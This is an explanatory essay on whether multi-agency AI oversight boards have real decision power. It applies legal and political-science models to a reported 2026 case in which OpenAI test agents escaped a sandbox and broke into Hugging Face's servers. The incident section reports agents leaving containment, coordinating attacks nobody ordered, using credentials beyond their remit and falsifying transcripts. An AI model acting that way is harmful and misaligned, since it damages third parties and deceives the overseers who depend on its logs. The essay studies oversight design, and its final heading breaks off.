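# Multi-Agency AI Oversight Boards: Real Decision Power or Symbolic Committee

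## What a multi-agency AI board is and what an incident asks of it

A multi-agency AI board is a body of several government agencies that deals with artificial intelligence. Governments call such bodies councils, committees or task forces. The newest American one is the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), which the US government announced on 4 October 2026. Governments usually found a board in response to an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operators set. Their usual worry is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the agents built on them. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

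Governments put several agencies on these boards because no single agency covers the whole subject. If a rogue AI agent breaks into a company, the incident concerns the police, the cyber-defence agency, whoever regulates AI developers and perhaps the intelligence services. A board has decision power if it can settle a matter so that others must comply or face a consequence. A symbolic board mainly shows concern or action, and its decisions don't change what happens.

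### Boards that advise, coordinate or decide

An advisory board studies a matter and gives its view to a minister, a president or an agency, who is free to ignore it. Its influence depends on expertise and publicity.

A coordinating board's members share information, divide up the work and agree how each will use the powers it already has. Their agreement does not bind any company, and members can often back out of it.

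A deciding board can settle a matter itself, usually by vote, and its decision binds someone outside the board. For example, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a board of financial regulators, can vote to put a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision.

A board's name, whether "council" or "task force", is a poor guide to whether it can make decisions or only give advice. The same body can also decide on one subject and only advise on another, so a reader has to check its founding document clause by clause.

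### Statutes, executive orders and who owns a power

The founding document matters because it affects what duties can be placed on companies. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can place a duty on anyone within its reach, name the agency that enforces the duty and set the penalty. An executive order is a written instruction from the US President to the executive branch. The President can use one to create a board quickly, seat agencies on it and tell them how to use the powers Congress has given them. But private companies are not part of the executive branch, so an order can place a new duty on them only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the President the power to do so.

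The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman, facing a strike during the Korean War, ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down because no statute authorised the seizure and the Constitution gave the President no such power of his own.

An executive order can reach further when a statute backs it. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, though critics doubted that the Act gave him that authority. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without the vote of Congress that repealing a statute would have required.

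Executive Order 14409, on the security of frontier AI, contains no such duty. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes how the order works. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA develop a classified test of hacking ability, in consultation with other offices. The director of the NSA alone then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before the first outside partners get it, but the developer may refuse. The memo warns that firms which see little benefit in taking part may stay out, leaving the government unable to evaluate the models it worries about most.

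California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, says a large developer "shall transmit" summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a clause reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm O'Melveny puts the penalty for breaking the Act at up to $1 million per violation.

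The Office of Emergency Services receives those summaries, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. If California set up an AI board that included both offices, the board could ask the attorney general to sue, but the attorney general could decline. The power to sue would be a member-agency power, meaning a legal power that belongs to one agency on the board and that the board itself cannot use. A board may therefore look powerful because of its members without having any power of its own.

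### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets, had no part in the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

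- **27 June, a warning.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 to 7 July, an outage.** The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew of and told JFrog, the maker of the software. OpenAI then chose to resume its cyber tests on 7 July.
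- **8 to 13 July, the attack.** Agents found another flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet and collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. From 11 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. No one at OpenAI had ordered it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the attacker out on its own decision.
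- **16 July, disclosure.** Hugging Face chose to publish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and stated that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was behind the attack.
- **17 to 20 July, attribution.** OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. After a fresh alert on 19 July it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes what came next: Hugging Face had already cancelled them, because the attacker had used them. The two companies worked out the answer between themselves.
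- **20 to 25 July, containment at OpenAI.** OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut network access and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It announced its role publicly on 21 July.
- **26 August, the reports.** OpenAI published its 37-page account and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and set their scope.

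The accounts differ on some details of the attack's timing and discovery. Hugging Face dates the hacking from 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, while OpenAI dates the compromise of the production servers from 11 July. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts of the discovery can be true, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July and OpenAI's alert came on the 19th.

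In its account of its response, OpenAI lists its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog as partners. It mentions no public body that had a role in deciding whether to stop the tests.

### Seven decisions

Somebody had to settle seven matters that summer, and any serious AI incident will raise them again.

1. **Whether the company must report the incident.** This depended on the place. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the European rule: providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the regulator inside the European Commission. OpenAI did tell the Commission before it went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,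 argue that the law covered this incident but may miss future ones. In California a state official testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local recorded.

2. **What data it must hand over.** A report can be very thin. The American state laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. They want agencies to have investigative powers because authorities often learn which details they need only after the event. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI, but the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, requests a briefing and compels nothing. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August, and by 1 September it had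 sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Access to the raw logs matters too, and so does checking them: Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

3. **Whom to warn.** Hugging Face warned its users before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaws on 6 July, and later contacted the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. Each company drew up its own list. A public agency might have drawn a longer one, since other firms run the same software.

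4. **Whether to order containment.** On 27 June this fell to OpenAI's on-call staff. Whether stopping that run would have prevented the July attack is uncertain, because the attack came from later runs and used a different flaw, but OpenAI itself concedes that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A board that needs a day to convene could not have stopped that. It could have acted in the eleven days between the first warning and the first escape in July, had anyone told it and had it held the power to give an order.

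5. **Whether to investigate and publish.** The outside reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their remit, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they write candidly that the wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR has since argued for deeper inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which would ask, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that even the EU's rules do not require an independent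 external investigation.

6. **What the company must fix before work resumes.** OpenAI answered this for itself in early July, restarted its tests, and had agents on the open internet a day later. After the attack it again wrote its own conditions for switching models back on, this time with restricted environments and closer monitoring. The outside reviewers had no mandate to judge them. GovAI's brief recommends that developers have to make plans to fix failures and that somebody follow up on whether they carry them out.

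7. **Whether to penalise.** Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left open whether the company would withdraw its complaint. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. In Europe, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported on 17 October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer whose models had also broken into outside companies during tests. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies at all, since it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relays one Commission official's answer, that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test and affects the European market. At the time of that article the Commission had neither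 found a breach nor imposed a sanction.

In the Hugging Face case, the companies made most of these decisions themselves, and public bodies became involved late, mainly in the first, second and last. When a government sets up a board in response to the next incident, the question is who has authority over each of the seven decisions, and why.

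## Testing whether a board can decide anything

A reader can test a board by checking its founding document for each of the seven decisions from the Hugging Face case: reporting, handing over data, warning others, containment, investigation, repairs and penalties. A board's power can differ between decisions, so each decision gets seven entries. The table explains these entries and fills them in for one case, the duty to report AI incidents under California's SB 53.

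| Entry | What to write down | Incident reporting under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The body or official with the final say | The attorney general, who alone can enforce the duty; the Office of Emergency Services only receives reports |
| Legal source | The clause that gives the power | A state statute |
| Trigger | The event that obliges or allows the holder to act | An incident above the Act's threshold, which the Hugging Face hack did not meet, according to a state official |
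| Voting rule | How many members must agree, and whether anyone has a veto | None, since one official decides |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts in time | No lawsuit and no penalty |
| Penalty | What a company loses by disobeying | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Appeal | Who can overturn the decision, and whether it stays in force meanwhile | The courts, which hear the attorney general's case |

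The most common mistake is naming the wrong holder. If a board may only "request" or "recommend" that an agency act, the agency has the final say and belongs in the first row. Whoever judges whether the trigger has been met may be a second, less obvious holder. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff judged whether the strange network traffic was serious, so a board that could act only on "serious" incidents would have depended on their judgement.

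The default outcome matters most when a board can't agree. Suppose a company must give 30 days' notice before releasing a model. If the company may go ahead unless the board objects, a deadlocked board has in effect approved the release. If the company needs the board's written approval, a deadlock blocks the release.

If a company can suspend a stop order by appealing in court, it may finish its test before a judge hears the case.

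### Staff, money and information rights

A board can pass on all seven entries and still not know what to order. The next step is to count the board's own staff, excluding officials who attend its meetings on top of another job, and then to check whether the board has its own budget and whether it can demand logs, model access and testimony, with a penalty for refusal.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what is decided. In its model, a "principal" has formal authority and an "agent" below her makes proposals. Examples include company directors and managers, and a supranational authority and a country. An AI board and a company fit the model less neatly, since the board doesn't hire the company it oversees, but they have a similar problem because one side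 has the right to decide and the other usually knows more.

Suppose there are several possible repair plans after an incident, and they all look alike until somebody investigates. The board has probability *E* of learning what each plan would do, and the company has probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes.

- The board finds out. It picks the plan it likes best, whatever the company wants. The chance of this is *E*.
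- Only the company finds out. It proposes the plan that suits it, and the board signs, because a plan chosen blindly could be much worse. The chance of this is (1−*E*)*e*.
- Neither finds out, and no plan goes ahead. The chance of this is (1−*E*)(1−*e*).

If a company is well informed (*e* = 0.9) and the board is weak (*E* = 0.2), the company in practice decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the board could legally overrule it every time. If better staff and access raise *E* to 0.6, the company's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *E* for a real AI board.

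How much the board gains from investigating depends on how closely its interests match the company's. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence, *α*, and define it as the average share of the board's best possible result that the company's favourite plan would deliver. If *E* and *e* are the chances that the board and the company, respectively, learn what each plan would deliver, the board can expect *E* + (1−*E*)*eα* of its best result, before the cost of investigating. With *e* = 0.9, raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.6 increases that share from 85% to 92% when *α* is 0.9, but from 34% to 67% when *α* is 0.2. A board that trusts the company therefore has little reason to investigate it, and will be slow to find out if that trust is misplaced.

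The result rests on the assumptions that each side learns everything or nothing and that congruence is above zero, so the company's plan is better for the board, on average, than no plan. The example also holds *e* at 0.9. In the full model, *e* falls as *E* rises, because a company that expects the board to overrule it puts less effort into gathering information.

The model fits AI incidents worst in assuming that doing nothing is harmless. It gives both sides a known payoff of zero for "no project", but if a company's agents are already attacking another firm's servers, the attack continues if nobody acts. If the tests continue whenever the board fails to act, the company also gets the outcome it wants in the 8% of cases in which neither side knows enough, and its share of cases rises from 72% to 80%.

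Even a board that knows little about a project has some leverage if the project can't go ahead without its signature. In an example from Aghion and Tirole, one of the possible projects would seriously harm the principal. If the agent can prove what his project does, the principal can refuse to sign until he shows that it isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a company that needed an AI board's approval to restart its tests would have to supply the evidence itself.

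Legal power can also make companies less forthcoming. In the model, an agent volunteers information that would help the principal investigate only if *β* > *e*, where *β* is the share of his own best result that he gets when the principal chooses. A company with *e* = 0.9 would have to expect more than 90% of what it wants from an informed board before it helped that board investigate. Few companies facing a possible shutdown would expect that much. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordination can encourage communication when the two sides' aims are close enough, but a board with strong powers over unwilling companies needs a legal right to their records.

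Two other conditions in the paper shift real authority towards the company without any change in the law. One is overload. A superior with too many matters to decide can look into only a few of them, and an AI board made up of agency heads is overloaded from the start. The other is urgency. A superior with less time is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look, and in the Hugging Face attack a board would have had only hours.

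### What voting rules do

Suppose a board of eight agencies votes on whether to stop a test, and each agency would vote to stop it in nine cases out of ten. If their votes are independent, all eight agree to stop in 0.9⁸ = 43% of cases, and at least five agree in over 99%. With the same agencies and opinions, the board would therefore fail to act in 57% of cases if it required unanimity, but in less than 1% if it required a majority of five.

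Agencies on a board rarely form their views independently. The members read the same briefing, which may be based on the company's own account, and several may answer to the same president. A case that puzzles one agency will probably puzzle the others.

Suppose instead that in 80% of incidents the facts are clear and every agency wants to stop the test, while in the other 20% each agency independently has a 50% chance of wanting to stop it. Each agency would still want to stop the test in 90% of incidents overall.

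| Votes needed to act | Independent views | Plain and hard cases mixed |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 43% | 80% |
| Six of eight | 96% | 83% |
| Five of eight | 99.5% | 87% |

Unanimity's much better result in the last column comes almost entirely from plain cases, which any rule could have handled. In the hard cases, a majority of five forms 36% of the time, and all eight members agree less than 1% of the time. A board's record on easy matters is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a disputed one.

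These figures measure only whether a board acts, and it may act wrongly. People sometimes use Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem to argue that large groups decide well. Under the classical theorem, a large enough majority vote is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* covers later versions with more suitable premises and discusses how shared evidence affects them.

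### Veto players

The arithmetic ignores differences in what agencies want. Tsebelis (2000) accounts for these differences in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for any change to the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

Every member of a board is a veto player under unanimity, but under majority rule a member is one only if the founding document grants a veto. In the example of eight independent agencies, requiring five votes including the chair's would lower the chance of action from over 99% to about 90%, because the chair refuses one time in ten.

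Tsebelis illustrates the difference with the European Union. For years its Council of Ministers decided unanimously, so any government could block a law. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, brought qualified majority voting into use, which requires a large majority but not unanimity. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. The treaties had already allowed qualified majority votes, but governments had agreed not to use them under the Luxembourg compromise. Anyone filling in the voting row should check how the board votes in practice as well as what its rules allow.

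Counting the members with a veto can exaggerate how hard it is for a board to agree on a change. Tsebelis shows that a veto player whose position lies between those of the others adds no further obstacle, because any change that satisfies both extremes also satisfies the one in the middle. He calls this absorption. If the commerce department wants light rules for AI companies and the cyber-defence agency wants strict ones, giving a veto to a third agency with a view between the two makes agreement no harder. But a third agency with a different concern, such as keeping a model available for military use, could block deals that the other two would accept.

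Absences can also turn a majority rule into something close to unanimity. If a board of eight needs five votes regardless of attendance, then when two members are absent, five of the remaining six must agree. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, that happens 89% of the time. When three are absent, all five remaining members must agree, and the probability drops to 59%. Tsebelis reports that the European Parliament, which needs an absolute majority of its members for some votes, concentrated its floor votes on Wednesdays to get enough members into the room. A board meant for emergencies needs deputies who can vote, or a rule that counts only the members present.

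Whoever writes the proposal also has an advantage. Tsebelis shows that a player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick the outcome it prefers among those acceptable to the others. A board that could only accept or reject OpenAI's plan for restarting its models would have had a veto, but OpenAI would still have chosen among the plans the board would accept. A board that can amend the plan or impose its own is in a stronger position.

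Whether veto players make a board safer depends on what happens if the board does not act. Each extra veto protects the company if tests continue unless the board stops them, but restrains the company if a release needs the board's approval.

### Whether anyone has used the power

The last check is whether the board has issued orders, delayed releases or imposed penalties, and whether the company complied.

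The number of times a board blocks a release can overstate or understate its power. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail. A board might never block a release because companies drop their riskiest plans before asking for approval. They also suggest looking at whom decisions benefit and who gets courted inside the organisation. For AI companies, the second test would be whether their lobbyists focus on the board or go straight to the president's staff.

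The number of times a board had reason to issue an order matters as much as the number of orders it issued. Two years without an order show little if nothing went wrong in that time. But if the board issued no order after any of three serious incidents, there is good reason to doubt that it will act after a fourth.

### Four results

With the law and the record both written down, the board gets one of four results for each decision.

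**Power held and used.** The board can bind a company and has done so when needed. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, is the usual US example of a multi-agency body with legal force.

A board may never use a power because the threat of it makes companies comply in advance, or because the board lacks the information, votes or political support to act. Evidence that companies changed their plans before a decision suggests that the threat works. Incidents that met the conditions for using the power but led to no action suggest that the board cannot use it in practice.

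A board has **influence without legal power** when it cannot give orders but still leads companies or agencies to do things they would not otherwise have done. The model people most often propose for AI is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and can only recommend changes.

The Super Intelligence Force may also belong here. According to media reports relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter has it coordinate agencies and send the president a report within 120 days. Among other questions, it is to examine whether AI labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has nonetheless told labs to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not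 be tolerated". The Force has influence over reporting only if companies now disclose events they would otherwise have kept quiet about.

A board is symbolic, at least for the decision in question, if it has no power over that decision and its existence doesn't change the outcome.

A board might have real power over data but only a symbolic role in containment, which would leave it well informed about an attack it couldn't stop.

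### Power as a matter of degree

This test may be too crude, because it sorts boards into those that decide and those that don't, while power comes in degrees. The best evidence for this comes from financial regulation, where many countries set up multi-agency committees after 2008 to watch for financial crises. Edge and Liang (2019) sorted 47 of these committees by their powers. Three had "hard" powers and could act directly. Ten had "semi-hard" powers and could tell an agency to act or explain publicly why it would not. The other 34 could only meet and communicate.

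A duty to comply or explain constrains an agency, because refusing has political consequences, but it leaves the final decision with the agency. The test sheet therefore lists the agency as the holder of the decision and the duty to explain as the penalty for refusing. This records degrees of constraint without treating a recommendation as an order.

A committee's strength also seems to affect what governments do. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, graded financial stability committees by whether they had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting process and tools. Only 13 were relatively strong. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely as those with the weakest to use the countercyclical capital buffer, a rule that makes banks build up extra capital in good times so that they can draw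 on it in bad ones. They also responded more to fast credit growth, the warning sign the buffer is meant for. Countries with smaller committees used the buffer more often than those with larger ones, probably because fewer agencies have fewer disagreements to settle.

A country that suffered badly in the crisis might want both a strong committee and higher buffers, in which case the committee would explain little. Edge and Liang adjusted for the severity of each country's bank losses and still found a difference. That makes it less likely that the crisis explains both, but doesn't rule it out, because a government's determination is hard to measure. They found no effect on the capital surcharge for the most important banks, which international standards largely fix in advance, leaving a committee little to decide. An AI incident leaves a board much more to decide, which is a reason to expect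 the board's design to matter. The banking evidence may not fully apply, though, because banks' capital changes over months and a rogue agent may need to be stopped within the hour.

### Coordination without orders

Another objection is that agencies can do useful work together without giving orders. They can share warnings, avoid giving a company contradictory instructions and learn which of them has the power to act. For example, the board could have warned more firms about the Hugging Face attack without any power over OpenAI, if somebody had told it about the attack.

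The financial evidence gives this objection some support. Edge and Liang estimate a roughly 45 to 50% chance that a country used the buffer when a committee or finance ministry could set it directly, or when a committee had a formal role in advising on it. That was about three times the chance in countries where the existing bank regulator set it. Since the first group includes committees that only advise, legal power may not fully explain the difference. A formal role may help even without that power, because somebody has to review the question regularly and give an answer.

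But many coordinating boards have no such place. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability, why, and what they can do*, a summary of earlier work by the same two researchers, describes most of the committees as designed to share information rather than to act. The member agencies kept the policy tools, so a committee had to persuade them to use those tools. According to the summary, the risk is that such committees improve monitoring and communication without improving results.

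Its recommendations include having agencies state in advance the conditions under which they would use their tools, which requires no transfer of power. The members of an AI board could do the same for an emergency. They could agree, for instance, that if an escape from a test environment is confirmed, the cyber-defence agency will warn affected firms that day and the competent regulator will demand the logs. The agencies would still hold the powers, and the board couldn't force them to keep their word. But everyone on the board would know when each agency had agreed to act, and which one was responsible if it didn't.

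## Why governments create boards without power

Most of the financial stability committees that Edge and Liang surveyed had no power to act. Scholars have five main explanations for why a government would create such a weak body. The public may want reassurance, the government may be copying arrangements that look proper, a minister may fear blame, opponents may have bargained the powers away, or agencies may have refused to share their own.

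Much of the evidence comes from British public inquiries and American presidential commissions, which differ from multi-agency boards. A public inquiry is temporary, sits outside the executive and investigates a past event, while a board often has ongoing work. Some inquiries also have more power than most boards. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chair of a statutory inquiry can compel testimony and documents.

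### Reassuring the public

Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that most people watch politics from a distance and cannot check what a new law or agency does. Organised groups, such as trade associations, can check, and they lobby over the details. A government can therefore calm the public with a visible gesture while the organised groups get the decisions they want. If Edelman is right, a board's founding should get far more publicity than its work, and public concern should fall once the board exists, even if nothing else changes.

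Edelman drew on studies of American regulation, including antitrust law. Public campaigns had produced tough-sounding laws, officials had enforced them weakly, and the people the laws were supposed to protect had rarely protested.

But people may stop protesting simply because the news moves on. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested a British version of the argument, that ministers appoint inquiries to kick an issue "into the long grass". He followed press coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003, of which 18 led to a public inquiry and 22 did not, using this model:

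MS = β₀ + β₁·time + β₂·PI + β₃·(PI × time)

Here MS is the amount of coverage, and PI is 1 if a minister appointed an inquiry and 0 if not. β₁ measures how coverage changes over time without an inquiry, and β₃ measures how much an inquiry alters that trend. Coverage faded no faster after an inquiry than without one, whereas β₃ should be negative if inquiries bury issues.

A sample of 40 events could miss a small effect, and because ministers choose which events get an inquiry, those events may differ from the rest in other ways. Coverage could also become less hostile without decreasing in volume. Still, if headlines fade after a minister appoints an inquiry, they would probably have faded anyway.

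A board's features may reassure the public only until it reports. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), Sulitzeanu-Kenan's later summary of the research, concludes that features such as an inquiry's independence make the public more willing to accept it as legitimate while it investigates. Once it reports, people judge the report. An AI board that never publishes its findings might therefore keep the public's trust longer than one that publishes poor ones.

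### Copying what looks proper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many structures because others expect them to. A hospital or ministry without the usual committee looks careless, whether or not the committee helps. If following the committee's rules would disrupt the organisation's work, managers keep the work separate from the rules. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and they expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection because an inspector would notice the gap between the rules and the work.

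A government acting this way would set up an AI board because other governments had one, without any AI incident at home to prompt it. It might give the board a similar name and membership. The board's annual report would count meetings and consultations, and no one would evaluate whether the board had changed how companies behaved.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) found evidence that American cities copied one another in adopting civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's own circumstances helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. Later they predicted little, which Tolbert and Zucker took as a sign that the reform had come to be expected of a proper city. This explains why a structure spreads, but it doesn't show that the late adopters ignored their new rules.

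Decoupling can also be reversed. *The Myth Incarnate* (Tim Hallett, 2010) describes an American primary school where accountability was mostly a formality until a new principal began to enforce it. A determined chair could change a symbolic board in the same way, if the board's founding document gave the chair something to enforce.

### Avoiding blame

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) starts from evidence that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often gain more by escaping blame for a failure than by claiming credit for a success. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) develops the idea, describing how officeholders arrange formal responsibilities so that blame falls on somebody else. With a board in place, a minister can answer awkward questions by saying that the board is looking into them, and if eight agencies share responsibility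 for a failure, it is hard to tell which one was at fault.

British politicians have been fairly open about this motive. *Britain's 'favoured response' to crises* (Critch, 2023) cites former deputy prime minister Michael Heseltine, who told a parliamentary committee that when members of the government judge an inquiry's outcome, they start with the allegations against ministers.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010), which examines when British ministers appoint inquiries. Sulitzeanu-Kenan searched national newspapers from 1984 to 2003 and identified 620 issues that had not led to an inquiry. Because only 6.6% of all cases had led to one, he used a method from medical research on rare diseases. He compared the events that had led to an inquiry with a random sample of those that had not, then corrected for the inflated share of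 inquiries in the sample. For example, if half of the events in such a sample had led to an inquiry, an event with an apparent 50% chance of an inquiry would have a real chance of only 6.6%.

For each event, he measured the amount of press coverage, the government's popularity and who was blamed. He classed blame on private individuals, companies or local authorities as remote. He also accounted for who was prime minister and how near the next election was. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and government popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

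The effect of media coverage is the easiest to defend, because the Inquiries Act 2005 allows a minister to set up an inquiry when events have caused public concern, and coverage is one measure of concern. The effects of popularity and blame are harder to explain without political self-interest, since a government's standing in the polls should make no difference if ministers only wanted to know what went wrong.

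These results support the view that politics determines whether an inquiry happens, but they don't show that most inquiries are symbolic. A minister can appoint one for selfish reasons and still get a searching report. Goodwin and colleagues note that a government that distances itself from a scandal by appointing an independent inquiry also gives up control over the findings.

It is also unclear how much blame ministers avoid by appointing an inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, ran two online experiments with 474 British citizens to test whether appointing an inquiry and publishing its report change whom people hold responsible. The experiments did not support the claim that appointing an inquiry makes ministers look uninvolved. Ministers may overestimate the benefit, or they may gain in ways the experiments didn't measure. An inquiry gives them a reason to decline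 questions while it sits, and it can delay a parliamentary or criminal investigation.

Another problem with Weaver's theory is that it could explain strong boards just as well as weak ones. A minister who wants someone else to take the blame could give a board full power and hold it responsible for the results. To explain why a board is weak, we have to add that the minister also wanted to keep control, or that someone else objected to a strong board.

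### Compromise with opponents

Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), traced ineffective agency design to bargaining in the legislature. A group that wants a new agency rarely has enough votes to design it alone, so it has to bargain with people who would prefer the agency not to exist. In return for their support, they ask for slow procedures, extra appeals and seats for their allies. Even the agency's supporters may want rigid rules, because they fear their opponents will control it after the next election.

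One of Moe's cases is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The law made the commission invite outside groups to draft its safety standards before it could write its own. This requirement gave business a role in setting standards and slowed the process.

Moe's argument works best for bodies that a legislature creates, because a president who founds a board by executive order needs no votes from the other party. Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) shows that bargaining can weaken a new body even when Congress takes little interest. She studied the founding of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council after the Second World War. Few interest groups lobbied over foreign policy agencies, and most members of Congress had little to gain from the issue. The main bargaining was therefore between the president and the existing departments,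 which wanted to protect themselves from the new bodies.

The Joint Chiefs are the closest of her cases to a multi-agency board. President Truman wanted to unify the armed services, and the Navy resisted. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the service heads sat as a committee while each still ran his own service. The committee had no chairman until 1949, and the first chairman had no vote. Members tended to give advice that none of them objected to. Congress did not give the chairman a much stronger position until 1986.

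Zegart's three bodies came out of the same postwar negotiations, so they can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Legislators might also withhold powers without intending sabotage, because they don't yet know which ones a new problem requires or because they worry about what a future government would do with them.

### Agencies that guard their autonomy

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) explains why departments resist coordination. Agency leaders believe their agency works best when it has a clear task and no rivals. They therefore fight others who want the same task, avoid jobs far from their main mission and distrust joint ventures, which leave them answerable for things they don't control. Wilson's examples include J. Edgar Hoover, who long kept the FBI away from narcotics cases. *The Blind Spots of Public Bureaucracy and the Politics of Non-Coordination* (2019), edited by Tobias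 Bach and Kai Wegrich, adds that agencies can also fail to coordinate unintentionally, because each one notices mainly what matters for its own work.

If this is why boards are weak, member agencies will keep their legal powers, supply the board's staff and insist on deciding by consensus. They will also send junior officials to meetings and share information late. American executive orders usually state that they do not impair any department's authority, but this clause is so common that it is little evidence about a particular board.

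Rivalry between agencies partly explains why they failed to share intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001. CIA officers knew in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had a US visa, but the agency did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Officials also misunderstood the legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and a board with more power would not by itself have corrected that misunderstanding.

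Agencies don't always resist a board. An agency that has to make an unpopular decision may want others to share the responsibility, and a small agency may gain influence by serving on a board with a large one. When agencies do resist, a president or legislature that cares enough can overrule them, as Congress did with the armed services in 1986.

### What American presidents use commissions for

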